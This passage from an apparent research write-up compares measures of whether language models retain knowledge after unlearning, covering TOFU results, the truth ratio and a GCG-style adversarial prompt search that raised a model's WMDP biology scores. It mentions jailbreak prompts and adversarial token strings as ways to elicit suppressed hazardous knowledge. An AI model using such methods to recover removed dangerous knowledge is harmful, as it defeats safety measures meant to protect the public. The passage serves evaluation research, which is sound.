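| Probability of a reworded answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| ROUGE, reworded | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
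| Membership inference, ZLib | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| ROUGE after a jailbreak prompt | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Membership inference, MinK | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Membership inference, LOSS | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Membership inference, MinK++ | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.61 |

Extraction strength came first. It measures how little of the correct answer the model must be given before it completes the rest word for word. Exact memorisation is the share of tokens the model predicts correctly when given the correct answer up to each one. Membership inference uses a model's probabilities to estimate whether a text was in its training data.

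The overall score is the harmonic mean of faithfulness and robustness, so it is low if either one is low. Dorna and colleagues chose it because a measure that always gave the same value would be perfectly robust but useless. The choice affects the ranking, since the truth ratio ranks first on faithfulness alone. With 30 models in each group, a faithfulness score near 0.9 has a standard error of roughly 0.04, so the small differences among the best measures may be due to chance.

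None of the twelve measures is multiple-choice accuracy. The closest is the truth ratio, which compares the probability of a reworded right answer with that of a similar wrong one:

p(right) / (p(right) + p(wrong))

The truth ratio was the best at separating models that had learned the facts from models that had not, but one of the worst at predicting how unlearned models would respond to retraining. If comparing answer letters works the same way, multiple-choice accuracy could be valid for ordinary models and still miss suppressed knowledge. The parallel is loose, though, because the truth ratio uses the probabilities of fully worded answers.

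### Validation on hazardous knowledge

The OpenUnlearning software can run WMDP, but Dorna and colleagues compared the measures only on TOFU. They acknowledge that the findings need to extend to other settings, and cite criticism that popular benchmarks are weak measures of progress. Extraction strength may work better for invented biographies, which models learn from a small set of texts, than for hazardous biology, which a model can express in many ways.

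Nobody appears to have published an equivalent comparison for hazardous knowledge. A control experiment by Feng and colleagues comes close for one kind of test, a GCG-style search for a revealing prompt. They trained a copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the WMDP biology exam until it overfitted, then used seven of the questions to find a string of tokens that worked on that copy. Putting the string before the questions raised the original model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%.

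The original model's weights had not changed, so an examiner who treated the higher score as a measure of the model's knowledge might be counting information carried by the string. Feng and colleagues calculate that a string of 100 tokens can hold about 1,500 bits, and that about 1,430 bits would be enough to store the answers to 55% of the exam. So the string could have held the answers, but it may instead have helped the model use what it already knew.

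The filtered models from O'Brien and colleagues could serve as the group without hazardous knowledge, but there are too few of them for a comparison like the one on TOFU. Researchers could create more test cases by teaching copies of a filtered model 1%, 3% or 10% of the facts on an exam, preferably in a harmless subject. They could then apply unlearning to some of the copies and see how small a remainder each measure detects. Facts taught this late may be easier to remove, as Deeb and Roger found with birthdays, so a measure that works on these copies would still need testing on models that learned the material from the start.
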